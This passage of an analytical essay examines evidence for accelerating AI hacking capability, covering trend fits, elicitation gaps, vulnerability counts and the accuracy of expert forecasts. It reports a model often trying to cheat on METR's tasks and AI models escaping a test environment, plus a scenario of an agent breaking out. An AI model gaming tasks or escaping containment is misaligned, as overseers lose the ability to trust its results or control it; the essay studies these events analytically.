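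Experts using similar data also disagree about when progress sped up. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that it sped up in April 2024, from about 8 to 15 points a year, several months before the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and growth two to three times as fast. But other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration. The three that did mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers.

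A recent change in slope is especially hard to estimate because few models come after it. Anthropic divided its own record into an early and a late part and found that the late slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the early one, depending on where the late part began. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of this analysis, gives early and late slopes of 15.5 and 28.8 points a year if the late part begins with Opus 4.5, and of 15.7 and 67.4 if it begins with Opus 4.6. In the second case, the late slope is based on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so any error in either score changes it greatly.

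Ho and colleagues tested how often such a method raises a false alarm. They ran their detector on artificial scores that contained no acceleration, and it still found an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average and in as many as 54 per cent in noisy conditions. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

AISI's estimates of task length are based on too few long tasks, as well as few models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five of them, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it considers a low limit. AISI can therefore say that both models exceeded its trend, but not by how much. The estimated doubling time before Mythos Preview was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single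 model was left out. That earlier trend is therefore fairly secure, and the uncertainty is mostly about where the newest models lie relative to it.

Sometimes the newest model's score is in dispute. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks models can complete, found that GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to cheat. When METR counted those attempts as failures, the task length at a 50 per cent success rate was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the length was more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is four and a half doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at recent rates. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

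A trend can also level off because models are close to the maximum possible score on the test. Anthropic tested models on 12 flawed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and added up the simulated money the models took. For its models since Opus 4.5, the total doubled every 0.7 months. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took about $35 million, so a better model could take little more, and a plateau on this test would not show whether progress has slowed.

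Finally, one model's result isn't enough to tell whether a jump is a one-time step, the start of faster growth, or progress that arrived early. Suppose a model is seven months ahead of trend. After a one-time step, progress continues at the old rate and later models stay about seven months ahead. If growth has become faster, the lead keeps increasing. If the jump only brought some progress forward, later models don't improve until the trend line catches up. AISI left the question open in May, although Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models.

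Later models have made the third possibility, that progress merely came early, unlikely. In that case, the best models should have stayed near Mythos Preview's level until about November 2026. But GPT-6 Astra was in use by October, and it solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Choosing between a one-time step and faster growth would require a security index that includes GPT-6 Astra and its successors and has enough unsolved tasks left to tell those models apart.

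## Separating a better model from more effort and money

A lead over the trend is measured in test scores, which depend partly on how much effort went into getting them. The same model can fail when given a plain request and succeed when given better tools, clearer instructions or a hundred more attempts. Mythos Preview arrived along with improved scaffolds and a lot of money, so its real-world results could have come from the model, the scaffolds or the money.

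### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model achieved in a particular test and what it could achieve with the best available prompting, tools, training and computing effort. Researchers can measure how much a change of method raises the score of an unchanged model, but they can't measure the whole gap, because someone may later find a better method.

Some early studies found large gains from using the same model differently. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised the accuracy of one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) reported that an open-weight model solved 15.9 per cent of a set of real programming problems with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent at least once when given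 250 attempts. The best single-attempt score of any system at the time was 43 per cent.

The gap was still large in 2026. Opus 4.6 never fully explained the OpenBSD flaw when Semgrep gave it the whole file, but found it every time when Vidoc Security had it work through the file in chunks. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had a similar experience with its own code. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare's engineers first pointed an ordinary coding agent at a whole repository. They estimate that one such session usefully covers about 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before the model's context window fills up. They now run about fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of weakness in one part of the code, and have another agent try to disprove every finding.

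A model's score also depends on the tester's access, because safeguards can block tasks the model is able to do. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. With no safeguards, the model completed 34. It also completed 34 for security teams that Anthropic had approved for authorised attack testing. For teams approved only for defensive work, the safeguards blocked 46 of the tasks. For everyone else they blocked all 50, so a tester with an ordinary account would have recorded a score of zero.

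Token budgets vary just as widely. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimated task lengths, but 100 million in some other tests, according to Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say*. At the list prices in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* ($25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written), one attempt using 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 with Mythos Preview.

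Differences in scaffolding and budget tend to exaggerate a new model's advantage. An older model's published scores usually come from the scaffolds and budgets of its time, so if testers give only the new model a current scaffold, they will credit the model with the scaffold's contribution. A scaffold designed around an older model's weaknesses can also hold a new model back, making its advantage look smaller than it is.

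### What a hundred attempts can do

The simplest way to spend more money is to try again. If each independent attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so even a weak model will probably succeed if it tries often enough. For example, a model with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

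| Attempts | Model that succeeds 2% of the time | Model that succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% |

Suppose one model is ten times as likely as another to succeed on each attempt. Ten attempts with the better model then give about the same chance of success as a hundred with the weaker one. Someone who hears only that "an AI system did it" can't tell whether the success came from a better model or from more attempts.

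The formula overestimates how many tasks a model will solve when attempts are not independent. Suppose a model solves 2 tasks out of 100 every time and the other 98 never. Its average success rate is 2 per cent, and after 100 attempts at every task it has solved two of them, whereas the formula predicts about 87. Simecek and colleagues' repeated runs showed that real models fall between this case and full independence, so putting an average success rate into the formula will usually give too high a figure.

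Some tasks don't allow unlimited retries. A person searching for a flaw in a copy of a program can fail a thousand times and lose only money, but an intruder in a live network may be noticed and thrown out. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of ending the intrusion, the chance of ever succeeding is 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or about 29 per cent, even with an unlimited budget.

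Repetition also requires a way to recognise success. At a 2 per cent success rate, a hundred attempts produce, on average, two right answers and 98 wrong ones, and somebody has to find the two. Brown and colleagues saw this in mathematics problems that had no automatic check. The right answer appeared more often as they took more samples, but their methods for picking it out stopped improving after a few hundred. Security suits repeated attempts unusually well because there is a clear test of whether a program crashed or an exploit worked.

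### Exploits from the models of January 2026

Three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested what this could achieve. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he describes asking agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The flaw was a zero-day that his own Opus 4.5 agent had found, so there was no published exploit to copy. He set up six scenarios with different goals and defences, gave each agent ten runs, and limited each run to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. A program checked whether each exploit worked.

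The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. Opus 4.5 solved four of the six scenarios and GPT-5.2 solved all six. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, and all four runs that Heelan started in parallel cost about $150 in total. The successful run would have counted as a failure under the original limit of 30 million tokens. Heelan could keep solving harder tasks by using more tokens, and wrote that in the end "the limiting factor was my budget, not the models".

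These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's statement that the newer Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero at building exploits by itself, but most of the difference is probably due to the targets. Heelan says that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and the exploits used known gaps in the defences, as those by human experts usually do. So models could already build exploits for at least a modest target before Mythos Preview, and the claim of novelty has to be about harder ones. Heelan's experiments don't show whether the January models could have exploited a full browser engine with a large enough budget. Heelan said nobody could know without spending the tokens, and asked AI developers to publish the results of very large searches of hard targets even if they found nothing.

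### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic searched OpenBSD, a hard target, on a large scale, but only with the new model. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times for a total of less than $20,000, and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other results. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. A search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and about $10,000.

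Such a discovery is cheap at $20,000, but nobody is known to have spent a similar sum on the same search with Opus 4.6 beforehand. An older model might or might not have found the flaw in a thousand runs. The possibility that it would have is hard to dismiss, because Theori later found the flaw with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though in a part of the code known to contain it.

### Why a count of flaws can't settle it

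Anthropic then paid for searches on a much larger scale. Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, gave Mythos Preview to companies and open-source projects that maintain important software. It included up to $100 million in credits, which would pay for 5,000 searches at the price of the OpenBSD one. The project grew from about 50 partners to about 200 by the summer, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). In August Anthropic committed another $35 million in credits to open-source security work, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

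Published vulnerabilities rose sharply at the same time. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was already 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April, and in May it was 262 per cent above, or 3.6 times the 2025 level.

The number of flaws a search finds is the amount of searching multiplied by the flaws found per unit of searching. A 3.6-fold increase could therefore come from a model 3.6 times as productive doing the usual amount of searching, from 3.6 times as much searching with models no better than before, or from a 1.9-fold rise in both. Easy flaws run out, so an unchanged model would probably have needed more than 3.6 times the searching. But nobody has published how much these organisations spent on searching in 2025, so readers cannot check whether searching rose that much.

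The increase had begun before Glasswing, too. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, says the flood of good AI-assisted reports began around March. In late May, he wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Most of the senders had no access to Mythos Preview.

The unit of counting is also a problem. Epoch AI counted CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One CVE can cover a single flaw or many. Mozilla, for example, put 316 Firefox bugs that its staff had found into three CVEs. A company that repairs a flaw in its own servers does not have to publish a CVE.

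Counts of Glasswing's results differ widely. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in October that the project had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. A month later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of those published that year. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and is openly sceptical of the project. Both figures may well be right, because the survey includes flaws in private software, while VulnCheck counts only public flaws with a traceable credit. Neither measures what Opus 4.6 would have found for the same money.

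VulnCheck also reports a rise in duplicates on Anthropic's public list of its findings in open-source software. Anthropic had marked 2 findings as duplicates in September and about 1,650, or 4 per cent of the list, by 2 November. VulnCheck takes this to mean that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait for attention. If so, other tools could find at least some of the flaws, although the list doesn't show which tools or whether they were older than Mythos Preview.

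### What the owners of the code reported

Organisations that tried Mythos Preview on their own software reached very different conclusions. In the table, the curl results come from Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), and the Firefox results come from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The totals for Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks come from *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the project's first weeks.

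| Code | Result | Earlier or other AI tools on the same code |
|---|---|---|
| curl | About 20 bugs, one of them a low-severity vulnerability | 200 to 300 fixes in 8 to 10 months, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities |
| Firefox | 271 security fixes in one release, 180 of them rated high | Opus 4.6 had found "an impressive amount" |
| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | Found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" |
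| Palo Alto Networks | More than five times the usual number of patches in a release | No separate figure |

Stenberg had expected a long list of vulnerabilities, but Mythos Preview reported only five. Curl's security team rejected four of them, three as false alarms and one as an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", though it might be "a little bit better" than earlier tools. In the same article, Stenberg is enthusiastic about AI in general and writes that all modern models are good at finding flaws.

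Neither curl nor Firefox can be treated as the typical case without considering who had already searched it. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. An old model can find 80 of them, and a new model can find the same 80 and 10 more. If nobody has searched the program, the new model reports 90 flaws, which looks impressive even though the old model would have found nearly as many. If the old model has already searched it, the new model reports only the 10 additional flaws. This smaller count looks less impressive but better measures what the new model adds, which is the ability to find half of the flaws the old model missed.

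Curl is close to the second case. Before Mythos Preview, three AI systems had already checked its 176,000 lines of code, in addition to years of conventional testing. Stenberg acknowledges that the first tools had easier bugs to find. Epoch AI infers that earlier systems seem to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could otherwise have found.

But curl still had vulnerabilities to find. By late May, Stenberg's team had confirmed twelve for the next release, one of them from the scan. Some of the others may have been fixed before the scan, but new ones kept turning up. In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's tool was showing an empty list. Fort's article *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* says that AISLE's system found six more within days. AISLE published the article and sells a competing product. In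 November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* described a new scan by Anthropic, which doesn't say exactly which model it uses for these scans. The scan reported 45 vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. By then, they had confirmed 81 from all sources in 2026.

The single flaw found in May came from one scan, which Stenberg didn't run and whose budget he didn't report. A scan costing a few dollars could have given quite different results from one costing a few thousand. The many researchers who found the other vulnerabilities had together searched far more. The curl result is weak evidence against Mythos Preview because it doesn't separate the model's ability from the effort spent. The rise in published vulnerabilities is weak evidence for the model for much the same reason.

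The Firefox figures are more favourable to the model, but Mozilla's methods changed too. Anthropic points out that the 271 flaws are more than ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Between the two releases, Mozilla also built its own scaffold, tuned it with Opus 4.6 and spread the work over many machines. Mozilla credits both the more capable models and its own "dramatically improved" techniques. Its monthly security fixes had already risen from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March, before jumping to 423 in April.

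Mozilla's breakdown of those 423 allows a better comparison. Apart from the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla's staff found 111. About a third of the 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models in the same scaffold, and a third from older techniques. That gives Mythos Preview roughly 308 fixes and the other models 37, a ratio of about eight to one with the same scaffold. This would be strong evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding bugs if the models had searched equally. But Mozilla doesn't say how many runs each had, and a team with early access to a celebrated new model would naturally use it for most of the work.

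Cloudflare also ran other frontier models in its scaffold, and its account is the most informative about where the models differed. The other models found many of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned about them better than Cloudflare expected, but they tended to stop after describing a bug. Mythos Preview went on to combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit and prove that it worked, which also made its reports quicker to check. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the other models, because Cloudflare had used Mythos Preview to adapt the scaffold to that model's strengths. Still, the scaffold alone seems unlikely to explain why the other models stopped at that point.

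Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of its usual attack testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. The company was also using OpenAI's models, so its results can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone. In April, Axios interviewed early users of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber or both. They said the new models were not radically more capable than the previous generation, but were faster and better at producing working exploits. Cisco's security chief added that the models worked best with experienced staff and a good scaffold.

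These witnesses agree more than you would expect from their headline numbers, except for Stenberg, whose report contained no exploits to judge. Those who compared models directly noticed the largest difference in building exploits, where Mythos Preview also stood out on Epoch AI's security index. Their reports on finding flaws could reflect either a considerably better model or a slightly better one that many people used intensively.

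### The same scaffold, the same budget, the same code

Separating a better model from more effort and money would require running the old and new models in the same scaffold, with the same budget, on the same code. Carlini and colleagues came close with their crash test, which gave each model one run at each entry point, so neither had more attempts. At the two lowest levels of severity, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs that Opus 4.6 did not.

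Two models can have the same number of runs but different budgets. If a run with the new model costs five times as much, a fair test gives the old model five runs for each run of the new one. The old model would not find five times as many flaws in five runs, for the same reasons that the formula for repeated attempts is too optimistic, but the extra runs might well close a twofold gap. They would do little to close a gap of ten to zero if the old model's true chance of success is close to zero.

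It would be best to test each model at several budgets, say $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and to record which flaws it finds as well as how many. If the old model finds the same flaws at $100,000 that the new one finds at $10,000, the new model has made an existing capability ten times cheaper. That can matter a great deal in practice, but it doesn't show that the old model lacked the capability. If the new model keeps finding flaws that the old one misses even at the highest budget, the case for a new capability is much stronger. The same people should check both sets of findings without knowing which model produced them.

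Mozilla could probably run this comparison with what it already has, since it describes swapping one model for another in its system as trivial. It could run Opus 4.6 on the version of Firefox from before the April fixes, with the same budget as Mythos Preview, and count how many of the 271 flaws it finds. Mozilla would also have to count any flaws that only Opus 4.6 finds, because the list of 271 includes only flaws that Mythos Preview found.

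## Checking what experts forecast beforehand

Most people who say whether a capability was forecast do so after the event. Even Barry, who could point to earlier test scores, wrote after the Hugging Face intrusion had become public. A forecast published beforehand would be stronger evidence if it gave a probability, a date and a test of success. Someone who writes only that something "could happen" is right whatever happens, and without a test of success people can argue afterwards about whether the event counted.

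### Why memory is a poor guide

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's sense of how likely it had been. In one, participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory or either of two kinds of stalemate. One group read only the account. Fischhoff also told four other groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been.

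Participants who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figure was 21 per cent among those who didn't know the ending and 38 per cent among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the ending did not remove the effect. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their forecasts. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and because of it an expert can sincerely say "I expected this" and be wrong.

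People also make the opposite mistake of deciding that an achievement never mattered once a machine manages it. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after the computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, he concluded that chess did not require thought after all. That was a reasonable conclusion about chess, but someone who draws a similar one after every achievement will never find anything new. Writing down beforehand what would count as impressive guards against both this habit and hindsight bias.

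### Surprise in bits

Given a probability, one can calculate how surprising an event was to the person who stated it:

surprise = −log₂(p),

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave beforehand to what then happened. The unit is the bit. An event with a forecast of 50 per cent brings 1 bit of surprise, one with a forecast of 25 per cent brings 2, and one with a forecast of 1 per cent brings about 6.6.

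In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how smoothly AI would advance, discussed forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils with six hard problems. Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8 per cent that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition for machines. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano, after emailing him, treated this as exactly 16 per cent. In a comment on Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he had started below 4 per cent and raised his estimate after looking at actual problems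 and medal thresholds.

In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model worked from the official problem texts and within the 4.5-hour limit. The contest's coordinators marked the answers as they would a pupil's. They did not examine the model or how DeepMind ran it, so we have only the company's word that it kept to the time limit. As Willison noted, OpenAI's model got the same score and failed on the same problem.

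This met the conditions as the two forecasters understood them, though not every condition of the Grand Challenge, which also required developers to release the system publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky had expressly set that requirement aside, and according to a comment under Christiano's post, the Manifold market resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation. But traders in a market with nearly the same title, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, ended up pricing "yes" at a tenth of a cent on the dollar, because that contract paid out only if the Grand Challenge or a second prize competition showed that an AI had won.

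With the rounded probabilities, the surprise was

−log₂(0.08) ≈ 3.6 bits for Christiano and −log₂(0.16) ≈ 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky.

A difference of one bit means the outcome favours Yudkowsky two to one, since 0.16 is twice 0.08. If no AI had won gold, the outcome would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano worked out both figures in advance. He first suggested that anyone who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold, but he withdrew this as a general recommendation because neither had thought very carefully about the question. Both thought gold unlikely, so the result shows only that Yudkowsky was less wrong about the Olympiad.

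Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at under 4 per cent, and this did not happen. He had defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. The 2025 models failed on problem 6. DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 in 2024, but the exception applied that year, and they did not solve problem 3. They also took two to three days. With a looser definition, people would have argued in 2024 about whether Christiano had already lost.

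### What biologists expected of AI

Experts can also badly misjudge how close today's models are to a given result. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The researchers then arranged the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

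Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected the capability to be more than five years away, but the paper dates results showing it to the months after the survey. The comparison with the teams did not yet exist when the experts responded, though they probably also did not know how well the models of the day were already doing.

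The respondents may also have overrated the virologists. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, experts with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8 per cent. A respondent who imagined that experts would get most of the answers right would have overestimated the score a model needed to match them, and so forecast too late a date. Either way, knowing virology did not give people a good idea of how capable the models were. When a new model astonishes a subject expert, it helps to ask which model that expert last tried.

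A later study found a large error in the other direction. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks, some with internet access alone and some with language models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast the results for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of those with language models would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2 per cent did, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without them, a difference of about one person. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 per cent, and the superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting tournaments) were closest, with 16 per cent.

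These two results are compatible because the first concerned answers to written questions, while the second concerned how well beginners did at hands-on tasks. Someone who responded to the first mistake by expecting more of AI on every task would have been even further off in the second case.

### How far the panels missed

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on such scores from 2021 to 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 44 to 67.5 per cent, when forecasters had expected 57.1. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the result fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

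The two reviews disagree about who did worst. The first says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, while the second says that the superforecasters made the largest errors and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. A larger tournament in 2022 does not settle this. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over 38 questions, not all of them about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

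Forecasts for 2025 were much better, with one relevant exception. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
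| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

After o3's results came out, the survey gave forecasters a higher starting score for three of these. On FrontierMath, for instance, the starting score rose from 2 to 24 per cent, which makes that forecast less impressive than it looks.

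The largest miss was on the hacking benchmark, where forecasters expected a rise of 27 points and the actual rise was 47. Epoch AI read the respondents' few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons. Some respondents had noted that the tasks were hard but had not extended the existing trend. Many also thought that AI developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. This second group may have judged the capability correctly and been wrong about what developers would publish, but the question did not measure the two separately.

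Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so they were not inclined to play AI down. Even so, they gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and related risks from medium to high within the year, which it did (1.7 bits of surprise). They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did.

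In a panel survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts forecast the length of the longest software tasks that any model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. METR's highest published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median member of the public expected 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

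Anthropic had announced that model on 7 April, almost two weeks before the survey began. Most of the progress the experts expected over the rest of 2026 had therefore already happened when they were asked, and the public's forecast was already out of date. This is a clearer case than the virology test of people forecasting something a model could already do. The panel's mistake was understandable, because its baseline was the last published measurement, and publication lagged behind the models. The survey covered software tasks in general, so it doesn't measure how well the experts foresaw Mythos Preview's hacking.

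### A forecast published before the summer

A report published in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion, defined highly autonomous cyber-capable agents as AI systems able to plan and carry out whole hacking campaigns against well-defended networks, over weeks or months, without human supervision. To meet the minimum standard, a system had to be able to carry out an operation that would otherwise take ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million.

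The report estimated that such systems would arrive between roughly 2028 and 2030. It set the threshold at a task length of one working month, about 192 hours, with a 50 per cent success rate, and extended two existing trends to that point. On software tasks, the best model had reached 6 hours and 34 minutes in December 2025. Reaching 192 hours would take 4.9 more doublings at seven months each, which gives late 2028. On security tasks, models had reached 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025 and would need 7.2 doublings at eight months each, which gives the spring of 2030. The report called this a suggestive sketch and gave no probability for it.

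The later date depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, as AISI had estimated by February, 7.2 doublings take 34 months, and the later date moves from spring 2030 to spring 2028.

The report also described an invented scenario, set in 2029, in which an American intelligence agency tests a hacking agent in a closed environment. The agent passes the test, then unexpectedly finds a flaw in the environment and escapes into the wider network, where nobody notices for hours. The report had anticipated the kind of accident that happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment through an unknown flaw. It listed failures among many interacting agents as another way for people to lose control.

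But they did not predict the July intrusion. The scenario was an illustration with no probability attached, so we cannot calculate how surprising the intrusion was in bits. It was set three years after the real event, in a government project instead of a company's benchmark test, and its agent went on to survive by itself for months. Elsewhere the report said loss of control was not likely with early systems of this kind. The July systems were weaker still by the report's definition, because nobody has shown that they could supply their own computing and sustain a campaign for months. The 2028 to 2030 estimate may yet prove right, but the July intrusion undermined the idea that only such a system could escape from testing.

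The report therefore deserves credit for anticipating the mechanism, and it is good evidence that specialists took this sort of accident seriously before it happened. It deserves little credit for the timing, since it is poor evidence that anyone expected the accident in the summer of 2026. Eleven months earlier, Dean (2025) had examined related questions in *Security Forecast*, including how likely an AI would be to succeed if it tried to take control of the servers it ran on. Because that question is about the chance of success once an AI tries, even a precise answer would leave open whether a model would try.

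### Forecasts picked out afterwards

A forecast can meet every formal requirement and still mislead if someone selected it because it came true. If 200 commentators each pick one of the next ten years at random for a capability to arrive, about 20 will be right, and journalists will interview those 20.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the latest models' security skills reflect long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. As an example, it cites a prediction from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent by early 2026, which it says was largely on point. The prediction was good, but it was about repairing software. The AI Digest's forecasters were asked about the same benchmark and about hacking at the same time, and their forecasts were somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too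 low for hacking. Someone could therefore argue for either a steady trend or a sudden jump by quoting only one of these results.

The remedy is to score all of a forecaster's predictions, including those about events that didn't happen. Suppose one pundit gives each of ten dramatic events a 90 per cent chance, another gives each a 10 per cent chance, and only one of the events occurs. People will quote the first pundit, whose surprise at that event was only 0.15 bits. Over all ten predictions, though, the first pundit's surprise totals about 30 bits and the second's less than 5.

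Some questions can't be scored cleanly even when they have a number and a deadline. Manifold's *Stephen Casper* (2026), a market named after the researcher whose prediction it tests, gave a 90 per cent chance that a system with hacking skills comparable to those of Mythos would be widely available by the end of 2026. It resolves to "yes" if the skills are widely recognised as comparable, based on expert opinion, benchmarks or industry consensus. Experts disagreed for months about how good Mythos Preview was, so they could easily disagree about whether another system is comparable.

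A strict test can exclude an event that most people would think relevant. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because the forecast covered only initial releases, and these models had already been released.

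### Expecting the skill but not the incident

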